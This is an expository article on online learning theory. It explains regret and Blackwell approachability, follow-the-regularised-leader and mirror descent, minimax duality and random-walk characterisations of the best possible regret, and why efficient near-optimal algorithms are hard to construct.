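# Why efficient algorithms with near-optimal regret are hard to construct for approachability and regret problems

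## What are regret, approachability and an optimal rate?

Online learning, a part of machine learning and game theory, studies repeated decisions without statistical assumptions. A learner chooses an action, observes its loss, and chooses again. An adversary who knows the learner's method may choose the losses to make it fail. Much of the field concerns two problems. In regret minimisation, the learner tries to lose little more in total than the best single action would have lost. In approachability, which David Blackwell introduced in 1956, each round produces a vector of payoffs, and the learner tries to steer the average vector into a target set. For either kind of problem, one can define the best guarantee that any algorithm could give. For general problems, nobody knows how to find an algorithm that comes close to that guarantee and runs in reasonable time.

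### The regret game

Most of the theory starts from online linear optimisation, which Gatmiry, Schneider and Jegelka (2024), in *Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization*, set out in its general form. An instance consists of two bounded convex sets in $d$-dimensional space, an action set $X$ and a loss set $L$. The game lasts $T$ rounds, and round $t$ goes like this:

1. The learner picks an action $x_t$ from $X$, knowing only the losses of earlier rounds.
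2. The adversary picks a loss vector $\ell_t$ from $L$.
3. The learner pays the inner product $\langle x_t, \ell_t\rangle$ and sees the whole vector $\ell_t$.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle x_t,\ell_t\rangle - \min_{x^*\in X}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle x^*,\ell_t\rangle .$$

The minimum has to stand outside the sum, because one comparator must serve for all rounds. (The displayed formula in Gatmiry and colleagues has it inside, which would compare the learner with the best action of each separate round. No learner can keep up with that benchmark, and their surrounding text makes clear that they mean the single best action.)

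Most of the difficulty of minimizing regret with convex losses already arises with linear losses. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, replaces each convex cost function with its tangent at the point the learner played. The regret on the tangents is at least the regret on the original costs, so an algorithm with low regret for linear losses also gives low regret for convex ones.

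Many algorithms keep regret to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$. In general no algorithm can improve on that power of $T$, but the constant depends on the instance. The *rate* of an instance is the smallest constant that any algorithm can achieve as $T$ grows. It is the limit of $\inf_A \mathrm{Reg}_T(A)/\sqrt{T}$, where $\mathrm{Reg}_T(A)$ is the regret of algorithm $A$ against the worst sequence of losses. The rate depends only on the shapes of $X$ and $L$, and especially on how those shapes behave as the dimension $d$ grows.

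### Follow-the-regularised-leader

The obvious strategy of playing the action with the smallest total loss so far can fail badly. Suppose there are two actions, with losses ½ and 0 in the first round and losses alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0) after that. From the second round on, this strategy always picks the action that loses 1. The learner's total loss is about $T$, while either fixed action has a total loss of about $T/2$.

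The remedy is to make the learner's choice less jumpy. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) adds a convex penalty $R$, the regulariser, to the past losses:

$$x_t = \arg\min_{x\in X}\Big(\sum_{s<t}\langle x,\ell_s\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\eta}R(x)\Big).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. A large $\eta$ lets the learner follow the data closely, and a small one keeps its actions near the minimum of $R$. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) presents nearly the whole field as variants of FTRL and a related method, mirror descent, which computes each action by updating the previous one. Hazan proves that one version of mirror descent makes exactly the same choices as FTRL when losses are linear.

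The guarantee for FTRL depends on the range and curvature of the regulariser $R$. The range $D$ is the gap between the largest and smallest values of $R$ on $X$. Curvature is measured in the norm dual to the losses, where $\|z\|$ is the maximum of $|\langle z,\ell\rangle|$ over all $\ell$ in $L$, the largest change in loss that a move $z$ between actions can cause. The regulariser is $\alpha$-strongly convex in this norm if, at every point $x$ and for every subgradient $g$ of $R$ there, $R(y) \ge R(x) + \langle g, y-x\rangle + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|y-x\|^2$ for all $y$. This requires $R$ to rise further above its tangent in directions where the adversary can change the loss more.

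The bound then takes a few lines. Let $\Phi_t(x)$ be the total loss of $x$ over the first $t$ rounds plus $R(x)/\eta$, so that $x_{t+1}$ minimises $\Phi_t$. The function $\Phi_{t-1}$ has curvature $\alpha/\eta$ and its minimiser is $x_t$, so moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ raises it by at least $\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}\|x_t-x_{t+1}\|^2$. Add the loss of round $t$ and rearrange:

$$\Phi_t(x_{t+1}) \;\ge\; \Phi_{t-1}(x_t) + \langle x_t,\ell_t\rangle - \Big[\langle x_t-x_{t+1},\ell_t\rangle - \tfrac{\alpha}{2\eta}\|x_t-x_{t+1}\|^2\Big].$$

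By the choice of norm, the inner product in the bracket is at most $z=\|x_t-x_{t+1}\|$, and $z-\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}z^2$ never exceeds $\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}$. Summing over all rounds, and using the fact that $\Phi_T(x_{T+1})$ is no larger than $\Phi_T(x^*)$ for the best fixed action $x^*$, gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \;\le\; \frac{D}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2\alpha}, \qquad\text{and with } \eta=\sqrt{2\alpha D/T},\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_T\le\sqrt{\frac{2DT}{\alpha}} .$$

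The first term accounts for the bias that $R$ introduces, and the second accounts for the learner's movement between rounds. The same inequality, with the same constants, appears as a theorem in *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023). Some formulas in Gatmiry and colleagues' paper multiply $D$ by $\alpha$ instead of dividing by it, and weight the regulariser by $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. More curvature for the same range can only improve the bound, so $\alpha$ belongs in the denominator. The misplaced $\alpha$ doesn't affect their main theorem, which fixes $\alpha=1$.

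Only the ratio $D/\alpha$ matters, since doubling $R$ doubles both $D$ and $\alpha$. A good regulariser therefore varies as little as possible overall while curving enough in every direction.

### A worked example with 1,024 experts

In the experts problem, the learner chooses a probability distribution over $d$ experts each round and follows one expert drawn at random from it. The action set is the simplex, which is the set of all such distributions. Every expert's loss lies between 0 and 1, and the benchmark is the best single expert. For example, there might be 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds.

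One natural regulariser is half the squared Euclidean length, which turns FTRL into a form of gradient descent. Its range on the simplex is about ½ and its curvature is 1 in the Euclidean norm. Loss vectors are then also measured in the Euclidean norm, where a vector with 1,024 entries of size 1 has length 32. The other standard choice is negative entropy, $\sum_i x_i\ln x_i$. Its range is larger, $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$, but it has curvature 1 in the norm that adds up absolute values, as *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) records. The matching measure of a loss vector is its largest entry, which is 1 here.

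Subtracting ½ from every expert's loss improves both. It changes the learner's total loss and the benchmark by the same amount, so regret stays the same, but it halves the maximum length of the loss vectors.

| Regulariser | Range $D$ | Longest loss vector | Regret bound | Bound after subtracting ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half squared length | 0.5 | 32 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Negative entropy | 6.93 | 1 | 372 | 186 |

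Textbooks often compare the quadratic bound, $\sqrt{dT}=3{,}200$, with the entropy bound, $\sqrt{(T\ln d)/2}\approx 186$. This overstates the advantage of entropy by a factor of two, because only the entropy bound includes the centring trick. With centring in both, the entropy bound is smaller by a factor of about 8.6, and this factor grows as $\sqrt{d/\ln d}$. The entropy bound then guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 per round after about 35,000 rounds, while the quadratic bound needs 2.56 million.

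With an entropy regularizer, FTRL also has a simple form, known as Hedge or multiplicative weights. The learner gives each expert a weight, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\,\cdot\,\text{loss}}$ after every round, and follows experts in proportion to their weights. The update takes one multiplication per expert per round.

No algorithm can guarantee regret far below 186. Orabona and Pal's *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (2015) uses a standard argument in which the adversary tosses a fair coin for each expert's loss. Every learner then expects to lose $T/2$, while the best of the $d$ experts does better by half the maximum of $d$ independent random walks. The paper proves that this gap matches $\sqrt{(T\ln d)/2}$, including the constant, when $d$ and $T$ are both large. Its explicit formula gives a negative bound at our numbers, so we estimate the random-walk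 maximum directly. The highest of 1,024 walks ends about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-case regret of any algorithm is roughly 160 or more. Hedge is therefore within about 15 per cent of the best possible.

Exactly optimal regret is hard to achieve even for prediction with expert advice. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) gives a constant-time algorithm for two experts that matches the exact optimum, about $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$. Over 10,000 rounds that is 40, compared with a guarantee of 59 for Hedge. According to *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026), the exact leading constant is known only for up to five experts. At five, the optimum is about $0.69\sqrt{T}$, while the Hedge bound is $0.90\sqrt{T}$. The same paper proves that from six experts on,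 no adversary strategy that depends only on the experts' current ranking is optimal everywhere. If the most studied problem in the field has no known exact solution at six experts, exact optimality is too strict a requirement for a general algorithm.

### The approachability game

In a two-player zero-sum game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player can guarantee the same expected payoff whether or not they know the opponent's mixed strategy in advance. The theory of approachability began with Blackwell's (1956) *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, which examines how much of this result still holds when the payoff is a vector and the player wants it to land in a convex set.

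In a single round, a player who must move first may be unable to reach a target that a player who moves second can always reach. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple example. The player picks $x$ between 0 and 1, the opponent picks $y$ between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair $(x,y)$, and the target is the diagonal $x=y$. A player who sees $y$ first can copy it, but a player who must move first cannot guarantee a match. Over many rounds, the player can copy the opponent's previous move. The running totals of $x$ and $y$ then never differ by more than 1, so the average payoff approaches the diagonal.

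Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability*, use a general form that suits the comparison with regret. An instance has an action set $P$, a loss set $L$, and a convex set $U$ of constraints. Each constraint $u$ is a function $u(p,\ell)$ that is linear (up to constants) in the action and in the loss separately, and the learner wants it to be at most zero. The approachability loss after $T$ rounds is the largest total violation,

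$$\mathrm{AppLoss}_T=\max_{u\in U}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,\ell_t),$$

and the rate is again the best achievable constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$. Nothing is lost by this format, since one can describe a convex target set by the half-spaces that contain it and treat each as a constraint. In the diagonal game the constraints are $x-y\le 0$ and $y-x\le 0$, along with their mixtures. Copying keeps the loss below 1 for ever, so that instance has a rate of zero.

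Blackwell's condition is that for every loss $\ell$ there is an action $p$ with $u(p,\ell)\le 0$ for all constraints $u$ at once. It asks only that the learner could comply if the adversary moved first. What follows from it is a sharp dichotomy:

- If the condition fails, every algorithm has a worst-case approachability loss that grows in proportion to $T$.
- If the condition holds, some algorithm keeps the loss to order $\sqrt{T}$.

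In the failing case, some loss $\ell$ makes every action violate some constraint by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The adversary plays this $\ell$ in every round. Because the constraints are linear in the action, the total violation of each constraint is $T$ times its violation by the learner's average action, so some constraint has total violation at least $\varepsilon T$.

The other case needs an equivalent form of the condition. Abernethy and colleagues use a minimax theorem to prove that Blackwell's condition holds exactly when, for every constraint $u$, there is a single action $p$ with $u(p,\ell)\le 0$ whatever the adversary does. A learner can use this form without knowing the next loss. Suppose there are $n$ basic constraints. Before each round, the learner totals the past violations of each constraint, replaces negative totals with zero, and uses the results as weights to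 combine the $n$ constraints into one. The learner then plays an action that satisfies this combined constraint against every possible loss. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) states Blackwell's algorithm with this last step as a separate subroutine, called a halfspace oracle.

To see why this works, let $w$ be the vector of weights and $v$ the vector of new violations. The squared length of the next weight vector is at most $\|w\|^2+2\langle w,v\rangle+\|v\|^2$, and the learner has chosen an action that makes the middle term zero or negative. The squared length therefore grows by at most $B^2$ per round, where $B$ is the greatest possible length of $v$. After $T$ rounds the weight vector has length at most $B\sqrt{T}$, so no single accumulated violation exceeds $B\sqrt{T}$.

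This proof gives the right power of $T$, but its bound can be loose in other quantities. With $n$ constraints that each change by at most 1 per round, $B$ can be $\sqrt{n}$, and the guarantee is $\sqrt{nT}$. The loss, however, depends only on the worst constraint, while the proof controls the Euclidean length of all of them together. *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) argues for measuring by the largest coordinate from the start when the goal is low regret. Blackwell's strategy is also not always practical. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that in general it cannot be computed efficiently, often because it involves projecting onto the target set, and that it does not reach the optimal rate either.

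### Regret as a special case

Regret minimisation fits inside approachability directly. Take any rule $\phi$ that turns an action into another action, and define the constraint

$$u_\phi(p,\ell)=\langle p,\ell\rangle-\langle\phi(p),\ell\rangle .$$

The regret against a rule $\phi$ over $T$ rounds is how much lower the learner's total loss would have been if it had applied $\phi$ to every action it played. The approachability loss is then the regret against the best rule in a chosen class $\Phi$, called phi-regret. Dann and colleagues sort such problems by what the rules are allowed to do.

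If each $\phi$ is constant, returning the same fixed action whatever its input, the result is the regret defined at the start of this section, also called external regret to distinguish it from other kinds. For experts, there is one basic constraint per expert, and Blackwell's algorithm follows each expert with probability proportional to the learner's positive regret against that expert. The combined constraint then equals zero for every loss vector. The Euclidean analysis gives $\sqrt{dT}$, the same 3,200 as the quadratic regulariser gave above.

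Swap regret is a stricter standard than external regret because it uses a larger class $\Phi$. On the simplex, this class contains every linear rule that moves the probability on each expert to other experts in fixed proportions, for instance "whenever you followed A, follow B instead". Suppose a learner with three experts follows A for 50 rounds in which A has loss ½, B has loss 0 and C has loss 1, and then follows C for 50 rounds in which C has loss 0 and the others have loss 1. The learner's total loss is 25. Every fixed expert has a total loss of at least 50, so external regret is negative. But switching from A to B in the first half would have avoided the entire loss, so swap regret is 25. Game theorists care about swap regret because when all players of a game keep it low, their joint play converges to a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating from a recommended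 action.

Both problems satisfy Blackwell's condition because, given a loss vector, the learner can play the best action against it. No rule that stays inside the action set can improve on that. A rate of order $\sqrt{T}$ is therefore always achievable.

Rules may even send actions *outside* the action set. Dann and colleagues call this improper phi-regret. They prove that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is still possible if every rule has a fixed point, meaning an allowed action that it leaves unchanged. If the learner plays a given rule's fixed point, the constraint for that rule is zero whatever the adversary does. Having a fixed point for every rule is also necessary if the adversary can choose losses in every direction.

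### What "efficient" and "near-optimal" mean

An algorithm is *near-optimal* if its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the rate times $\sqrt{T}$, where the constant is the same for all instances in all dimensions. Some results, identified in the text, fall short by a logarithmic factor. Since the rate describes very long games, a near-optimal algorithm may not be the best one for a short game in high dimension.

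An algorithm is *efficient* if its computing time per round is polynomial in the dimension and the number of rounds. Hazan's example is choosing a route through a network whose travel times change every day. Running Hedge with each route as an expert gives low regret, because the regret depends on the logarithm of the number of routes. But a road of 30 stages with two alternatives at each stage has 60 segments and over a billion routes, which is too many to store a weight for each. The same problem can be described as a flow through the network, with one number per segment and a few equations per junction, and efficient algorithms exist for that description. The dimension in this example is therefore the number of segments, not the number of routes.

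This definition doesn't specify how the algorithm accesses the sets $X$ and $L$, which may have far too many corners to list. It usually does so through an oracle, a subroutine that answers one kind of question about a set. A membership oracle checks whether a given point lies in the set. A separation oracle also returns a hyperplane between the point and the set if the point lies outside. A linear optimisation oracle finds a point in the set that minimises a given linear function, which in the routing problem means computing a shortest path. Approachability also involves the halfspace oracle, and some phi-regret algorithms need a fixed-point oracle, which finds an action that a given rule leaves unchanged. Whether a problem counts as efficiently solvable can depend on which oracles one assumes.

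Almost all the debate in this literature is about how regret bounds depend on the dimension $d$. One example is linear swap regret, where the action set is a general convex set and the rules are all affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) from that set to itself. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only earlier polynomial-time algorithm had a regret bound of order $d^4\sqrt{T}$ or worse. The paper's own algorithm achieves order $d\sqrt{T}$, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general once $T$ is at least of order $d^4$. Although both bounds grow as $\sqrt{T}$, the number of rounds needed for a given average regret falls from order $d^8$ to order $d^2$, which at $d=10$ is a factor of a million before constants. However, the new algorithm first has to reshape the action set, and this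 preprocessing, which is not counted in the running time, may itself be inefficient. An older method reaches $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors without that step, but it is not computationally efficient.

For online linear optimisation, the difficulty is finding the right regulariser. Any strongly convex $R$ gives FTRL a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove that some choice of $R$ is near-optimal for sets that are symmetric about the origin. On the simplex, entropy is a known good choice, but there is no such formula for an arbitrary pair of sets. Dann and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ideally one would design efficient algorithms that match the optimal rate of each instance, but that even for online linear optimisation "it is unclear how to construct efficient learning algorithms with near-optimal regret bounds". They instead asked when one can translate a hard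 instance into a simpler one.

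## What determines the best possible regret, and does a simple algorithm reach it?

Fix an instance of online linear optimisation and a number of rounds $T$. The *value* of the game is the regret that results when both sides play perfectly:

$$V_T=\inf_{x_1\in X}\sup_{\ell_1\in L}\cdots\inf_{x_T\in X}\sup_{\ell_T\in L}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T\langle x_t,\ell_t\rangle-\min_{x\in X}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle x,\ell_t\rangle\Big).$$

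The infima and suprema alternate in the order of play. No algorithm can guarantee regret below $V_T$, but algorithms can come arbitrarily close to it, so $V_T/\sqrt T$ tends to the rate. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) replaces each random action by its mean, which does at least as well when losses are convex, so randomizing doesn't help the learner.

### Letting the adversary go first

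The formula for $V_T$ has $2T$ nested operations, so it is hard to see how the shapes of $X$ and $L$ affect $V_T$. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) shows how to remove the learner from the formula.

Start with the last round. Let the adversary draw $\ell_T$ from a probability distribution instead of choosing it outright. This changes nothing, because the best distribution can put all its weight on one vector. But the expected regret is now linear in the distribution and convex in the learner's action, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two players to swap places. The adversary announces a distribution, and the learner then picks the best action against it. The same swap works in round $T-1$, then in round $T-2$, and so on back to the start. The result is

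$$V_T=\sup_{P}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\min_{x\in X}\big\langle x,\mathbb E[\ell_t\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_{t-1}]\big\rangle-\min_{x\in X}\Big\langle x,\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t\Big\rangle\Big],$$

where $P$ ranges over all joint distributions of the $T$ losses. The learner now knows the distribution of each loss before acting, and still suffers regret, because the benchmark is chosen after the draws are known.

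The same paper uses this formula to explain why linear losses lead to regret of order $\sqrt T$. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the smallest expected loss of any action under a distribution $p$, which is a concave function of $p$. If the adversary draws every loss independently from $p$, the regret per round is the gap between $\Phi(p)$ and the expected value of $\Phi$ at the empirical distribution of the draws. With linear losses, $\Phi$ can have a sharp corner at a distribution where two actions are equally good. The empirical distribution typically differs from $p$ by about $1/\sqrt T$, and at a corner the gap is of the same order. Curved losses smooth out the corner, and if every loss is $\sigma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the value is at most $(8G^2/\sigma)\ln T$.

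Abernethy and colleagues obtained these bounds with a proof that a good algorithm exists, but the proof doesn't show how to construct one.

### From a game to a random walk

With linear losses, the adversary can make the first sum in the dual formula zero by giving every loss a conditional mean of zero. The learner's expected loss is then zero whatever it plays, so the expected regret is what the best fixed action in hindsight gains from random fluctuations in the losses.

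From here on, suppose that $X$ and $L$ are both symmetric about the origin. Write $h(v)=\max_{x\in X}\langle x,v\rangle$ for the most that a fixed action can gain from a total loss vector $v$. In each round the adversary picks a vector $\ell_t$ from $L$ and tosses a fair coin $\varepsilon_t=\pm1$ to decide between $\ell_t$ and $-\ell_t$. The choice of $\ell_t$ may depend on how earlier coins fell. The largest expected gain is

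$$M_T=\sup\;\mathbb E\;h\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T\varepsilon_t\,\ell_t(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{t-1})\Big).$$

Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Convex Games in Banach Spaces*, proved that the value is at least as large as the expected gain from any such fair sequence. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *On the Universality of Online Mirror Descent*, state the two-sided result, which they credit to earlier work:

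$$M_T\;\le\;V_T\;\le\;2M_T .$$

So the best possible regret is within a factor of two of the expected size of a random walk, with steps taken from $L$ and size measured by $X$.

The upper half comes from a symmetrisation argument:

1. In the dual formula, replace the learner's best response in each round by the action that turns out best in hindsight. This can only increase the expression.
2. Replace each conditional mean by a second, independent draw $\ell'_t$ from the same distribution. The regret is now at most the expected maximum over $x$ of $\sum_t\langle x,\ell'_t-\ell_t\rangle$.
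3. In the last round the two draws are interchangeable, so multiplying their difference by a coin toss changes nothing. Fix the worst pair of vectors for that round, and repeat for the round before.
4. What remains is a signed sum of differences. Split it into two signed sums, each of which has expected gain at most $M_T$.

It matters that steps may depend on earlier coins. The 2009 paper states its version of the bound with steps fixed in advance, but its proof moves the worst-case choice of the last loss in front of an average over the earlier losses, which isn't valid in general.

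The two kinds of walk differ even in the plane. Let $X$ and $L$ both be the unit disc. An adversary who watches the running total can always step at right angles to it, so after $T$ rounds the total has length exactly $\sqrt T$, however the coins fall. If the steps are fixed in advance, the average length reaches only about $0.89\sqrt T$. Half the squared length is a regulariser with range ½ and curvature 1, so FTRL has regret at most $\sqrt{2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot T}=\sqrt T$. The value of this game is therefore exactly $\sqrt T$, the lower end of the two-sided bound.

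The random walk also shows how regret depends on dimension. Let $X$ be the set of vectors with $\sum_i x_i^4\le1$ in $d=10{,}000$ dimensions, and let each loss have one nonzero coordinate, of size at most 1. If the adversary uses a new coordinate in every round, the losses after $T$ rounds sum to a vector with $T$ entries of size 1, and a fixed action gains $T^{3/4}$ from it. The adversary runs out of new coordinates after 10,000 rounds, when the regret is about 1,000. After that the coordinates repeat, and regret grows like $d^{1/4}\sqrt T=10\sqrt T$, up to a constant. In infinitely many dimensions the adversary never runs out, and Sridharan and Tewari proved that the power of $T$ then depends on the geometry of the space.

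The link between regret and random walks extends beyond linear losses. For online prediction of labels with absolute-value loss, *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) records the same factor-of-two match between the value and a sign-dependent random sum, called the sequential Rademacher complexity. In the other direction, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities*, used regret bounds for mirror descent to bound how far random sums stray.

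### Solving the game backwards

The definition of the value already contains an optimal algorithm, which Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012), in *Relax and Localize*, write as a recursion from the last round to the first. When losses are linear, the future depends on the past only through the running total $s$ of the loss vectors. Let $W_n(s)$ be the smallest final regret the learner can guarantee with $n$ rounds left, leaving out the losses already paid. Then

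$$W_0(s)=h(s),\qquad W_n(s)=\min_{x\in X}\max_{\ell\in L}\big[\langle x,\ell\rangle+W_{n-1}(s+\ell)\big],$$

the value is $V_T=W_T(0)$, and the optimal action is the $x$ that attains the minimum.

In one dimension this takes a few lines. Let actions and losses be numbers between $-1$ and $1$, so that $W_0(s)=|s|$. With one round left, $W_1(0)=1$ and $W_1(2)=2$. If the running total is 1 with two rounds left, a loss of $+1$ gives $x+W_1(2)=x+2$ and a loss of $-1$ gives $-x+W_1(0)=-x+1$. The learner makes these equal by playing $x=-1/2$, for a value of 1.5. By symmetry, the three-round game also has value 1.5, which is the average distance from the origin after three steps of $\pm1$ chosen by fair coin tosses.

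The table can be very large because it needs an entry for every possible running total. If there are ten coordinates, each with a loss of $+1$ or $-1$ per round, then after 1,000 rounds each coordinate can have any of 1,001 totals. That makes about $10^{30}$ combinations, and each entry requires a minimisation against 1,024 possible loss vectors. If the losses aren't linear, the running total may not be enough, and the table then needs an entry for every history. Even with two possible losses per round, there are about $10^{301}$ histories of 1,000 rounds. Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, calls generic algorithms of this kind "in general not at all tractable".

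Rakhlin and colleagues propose replacing $W_n$ with an upper bound that is easier to compute. The bound must be at least $h(s)$ at the end of the game, and in every earlier round the learner must have a move that keeps the loss plus the new bound no larger than the old bound. The learner's regret is then at most the bound at the start. One such bound gives Hedge, with regret at most $2\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ over $N$ actions whose losses lie between $-1$ and $1$, and another gives mirror descent. A regulariser can therefore also be understood as an easily computed substitute for the worst possible future. In some problems, steps fixed in advance are nearly as good for the adversary as sign-dependent ones, and there the learner can also estimate the future by simulating random losses. In general, though, the method still requires finding an upper bound that is both tight and quick to evaluate.

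### A fine net of experts

Another generic method ignores the geometry and reduces the problem to the experts problem. It chooses a finite set of actions, called a net, such that every action in $X$ lies within distance $\delta$ of some point of the net. It then runs Hedge with each net point as an expert and plays the weighted average of the points.

If actions have length at most $r$, a net needs at most $(1+2r/\delta)^d$ points. Such a net can be built by adding actions that are more than $\delta$ away from all earlier ones until no more fit. Balls of radius $\delta/2$ around these points don't overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius $r+\delta/2$, so comparing volumes gives the bound. If losses have length at most $G$ and $\delta=1/(GT)$, the best net point loses at most 1 more in total than the best action, and the net has at most $(1+2rGT)^d$ points. For $r=G=1$, $T=1{,}000$ and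 $d=10$, that is $2{,}001^{10}$, or about $10^{33}$ weights to update in every round.

This method isn't near-optimal either. With losses between $-1$ and $1$, the Hedge bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, or about 390 for $10^{33}$ experts. Gradient descent on the same ball guarantees regret of at most 32. A coarser net, with $\delta=1/\sqrt T$, still has about $10^{18}$ points and a regret bound of 320. In general the bound grows like $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$, while the optimum for the ball doesn't depend on the dimension.

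The gap between the regret of the reduction to experts and the best possible regret depends on the action set. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) considers sets of vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1, such as the routes through a network. These sets are finite, so no net is needed and each action can be an expert. The paper proves that Hedge is then within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the best possible regret for every such set, but that it does not reach the optimum for some of them. It is an open question whether some variant of Hedge is near-optimal for every finite set of vectors.

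Nets cause the same trouble in online calibration, where a forecaster must announce probabilities that match observed frequencies. The standard algorithms choose forecasts from a grid. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, note that a grid of accuracy $\varepsilon$ needs $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ points, so the number of rounds grows exponentially in $d$. Their algorithm avoids the grid by forecasting weighted averages of past outcomes. For $d$ simultaneous yes-or-no events, it needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, polynomial in $d$ for any fixed accuracy.

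### Mirror descent is nearly optimal

Neither generic method is practical, but a simple one comes close to the value. Srebro and colleagues proved that for every pair of symmetric convex sets, some regulariser makes mirror descent nearly optimal. The result also holds for FTRL, because it coincides with one version of mirror descent when losses are linear. (The earlier paper by Sridharan and Tewari covers the case where $L$ is the dual of $X$, so $L$ contains exactly the vectors $\ell$ with $h(\ell)\le1$.) The proof has three steps.

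**Low regret implies martingale type.** A martingale is a random running total whose expected next value always equals its present value. The signed sums above are martingales. Write $\|\ell\|_L$ for the factor by which one must scale $L$ for $\ell$ to lie on its boundary, so that vectors in $L$ have size at most 1. The pair of sets has *martingale type* $p$ with constant $C$ if, for every starting point $v$ and every sign-dependent choice of steps of any size,

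$$\mathbb E\,h\Big(v+\sum_t\varepsilon_t\ell_t\Big)^p\;\le\;C^p\Big(\|v\|_L^p+\sum_t\mathbb E\,\|\ell_t\|_L^p\Big).$$

For the Euclidean ball this holds with $p=2$ and $C=1$. It is Pythagoras's theorem on average, since the cross terms cancel.

Suppose the value is at most $V\sqrt T$ for every $T$. The two-sided bound then controls walks whose steps all have size at most 1. Martingale type is a stronger property, because its bound depends on the actual size of each step. To prove it, Srebro and colleagues adapt an argument of Gilles Pisier. They sort the steps into groups of similar size, apply the bound for equal steps to each group, and add up the results. For $p<2$ the contributions of the groups shrink geometrically, and their sum is of order $V/(2-p)$. At $p=2$ every group contributes equally and the sum diverges. Passing from the worst-case total of step sizes to the average total adds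 another factor of order $1/(2-p)$. The final constant is $C=1104\,V/(2-p)^2$, for every $p$ below 2.

**Martingale type implies a regulariser.** Suppose for simplicity that type 2 holds with constant $C$. Define a function on loss totals by

$$\Psi^*(v)=\sup\Big\{\frac1{C^2}\,\mathbb E\,h\Big(v+\sum_t\varepsilon_t\ell_t\Big)^2-\sum_t\mathbb E\,\|\ell_t\|_L^2\Big\},$$

where the supremum is over all sign-dependent plans of any length. One can think of a gambler who starts at $v$, may add fair random steps at a price equal to their squared size, and at the end collects $h^2/C^2$. Type 2 limits the gambler's profit to $\|v\|_L^2$. Stopping at once already earns $h(v)^2/C^2$.

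The useful property of $\Psi^*$ is that it can't bend upwards too sharply. Start the gambler halfway between two points $v$ and $w$. One possible plan is to use the first coin to jump to $v$ or to $w$, at a price of $\|(v-w)/2\|_L^2$, and then play the best plan from there. Hence

$$\Psi^*\Big(\frac{v+w}2\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{\Psi^*(v)+\Psi^*(w)}2-\Big\|\frac{v-w}2\Big\|_L^2 .$$

Convex duality turns a limit on the curvature of one function into a guarantee of curvature for its conjugate. The regulariser is that conjugate,

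$$R(x)=\sup_v\big\{\langle x,v\rangle-\Psi^*(v)\big\}.$$

The regularizer $R$ is strongly convex in the norm that FTRL needs, which is the dual of the norm used to measure the losses. Since $\Psi^*(v)\ge h(v)^2/C^2$, the range of $R$ on $X$ is at most $C^2/4$. For the Euclidean ball, the gambler gains nothing by continuing to play, so $\Psi^*(v)$ is the squared length of $v$, $R(x)$ is a quarter of the squared length of $x$, and the construction recovers gradient descent.

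The regulariser $R$ has curvature $\alpha$ at least ½ and range $D$ at most $C^2/4$. The ratio $D/\alpha$ is therefore at most $C^2/2$, so the FTRL regret bound $\sqrt{2DT/\alpha}$ is at most $C\sqrt T$. If $C$ were within a constant factor of the rate, the algorithm would be near-optimal in the full sense.

Srebro and colleagues couldn't take $p=2$, because their constant blows up there. They chose $p=2-1/\ln T$ instead, which makes the constant $1104\,V(\ln T)^2$. For regret of order $\sqrt T$, their theorem then guarantees that mirror descent has total regret at most

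$$6002\;V\,(\ln T)^2\,\sqrt T .$$

The constant 6002 is $1104\times2\times e$, rounded. The 2 comes from their general bound for mirror descent, and the $e$ comes from using an exponent slightly below 2. The sentence after the theorem has a single logarithm, as does the summary by Gatmiry and colleagues, but the lemmas as printed give a squared logarithm.

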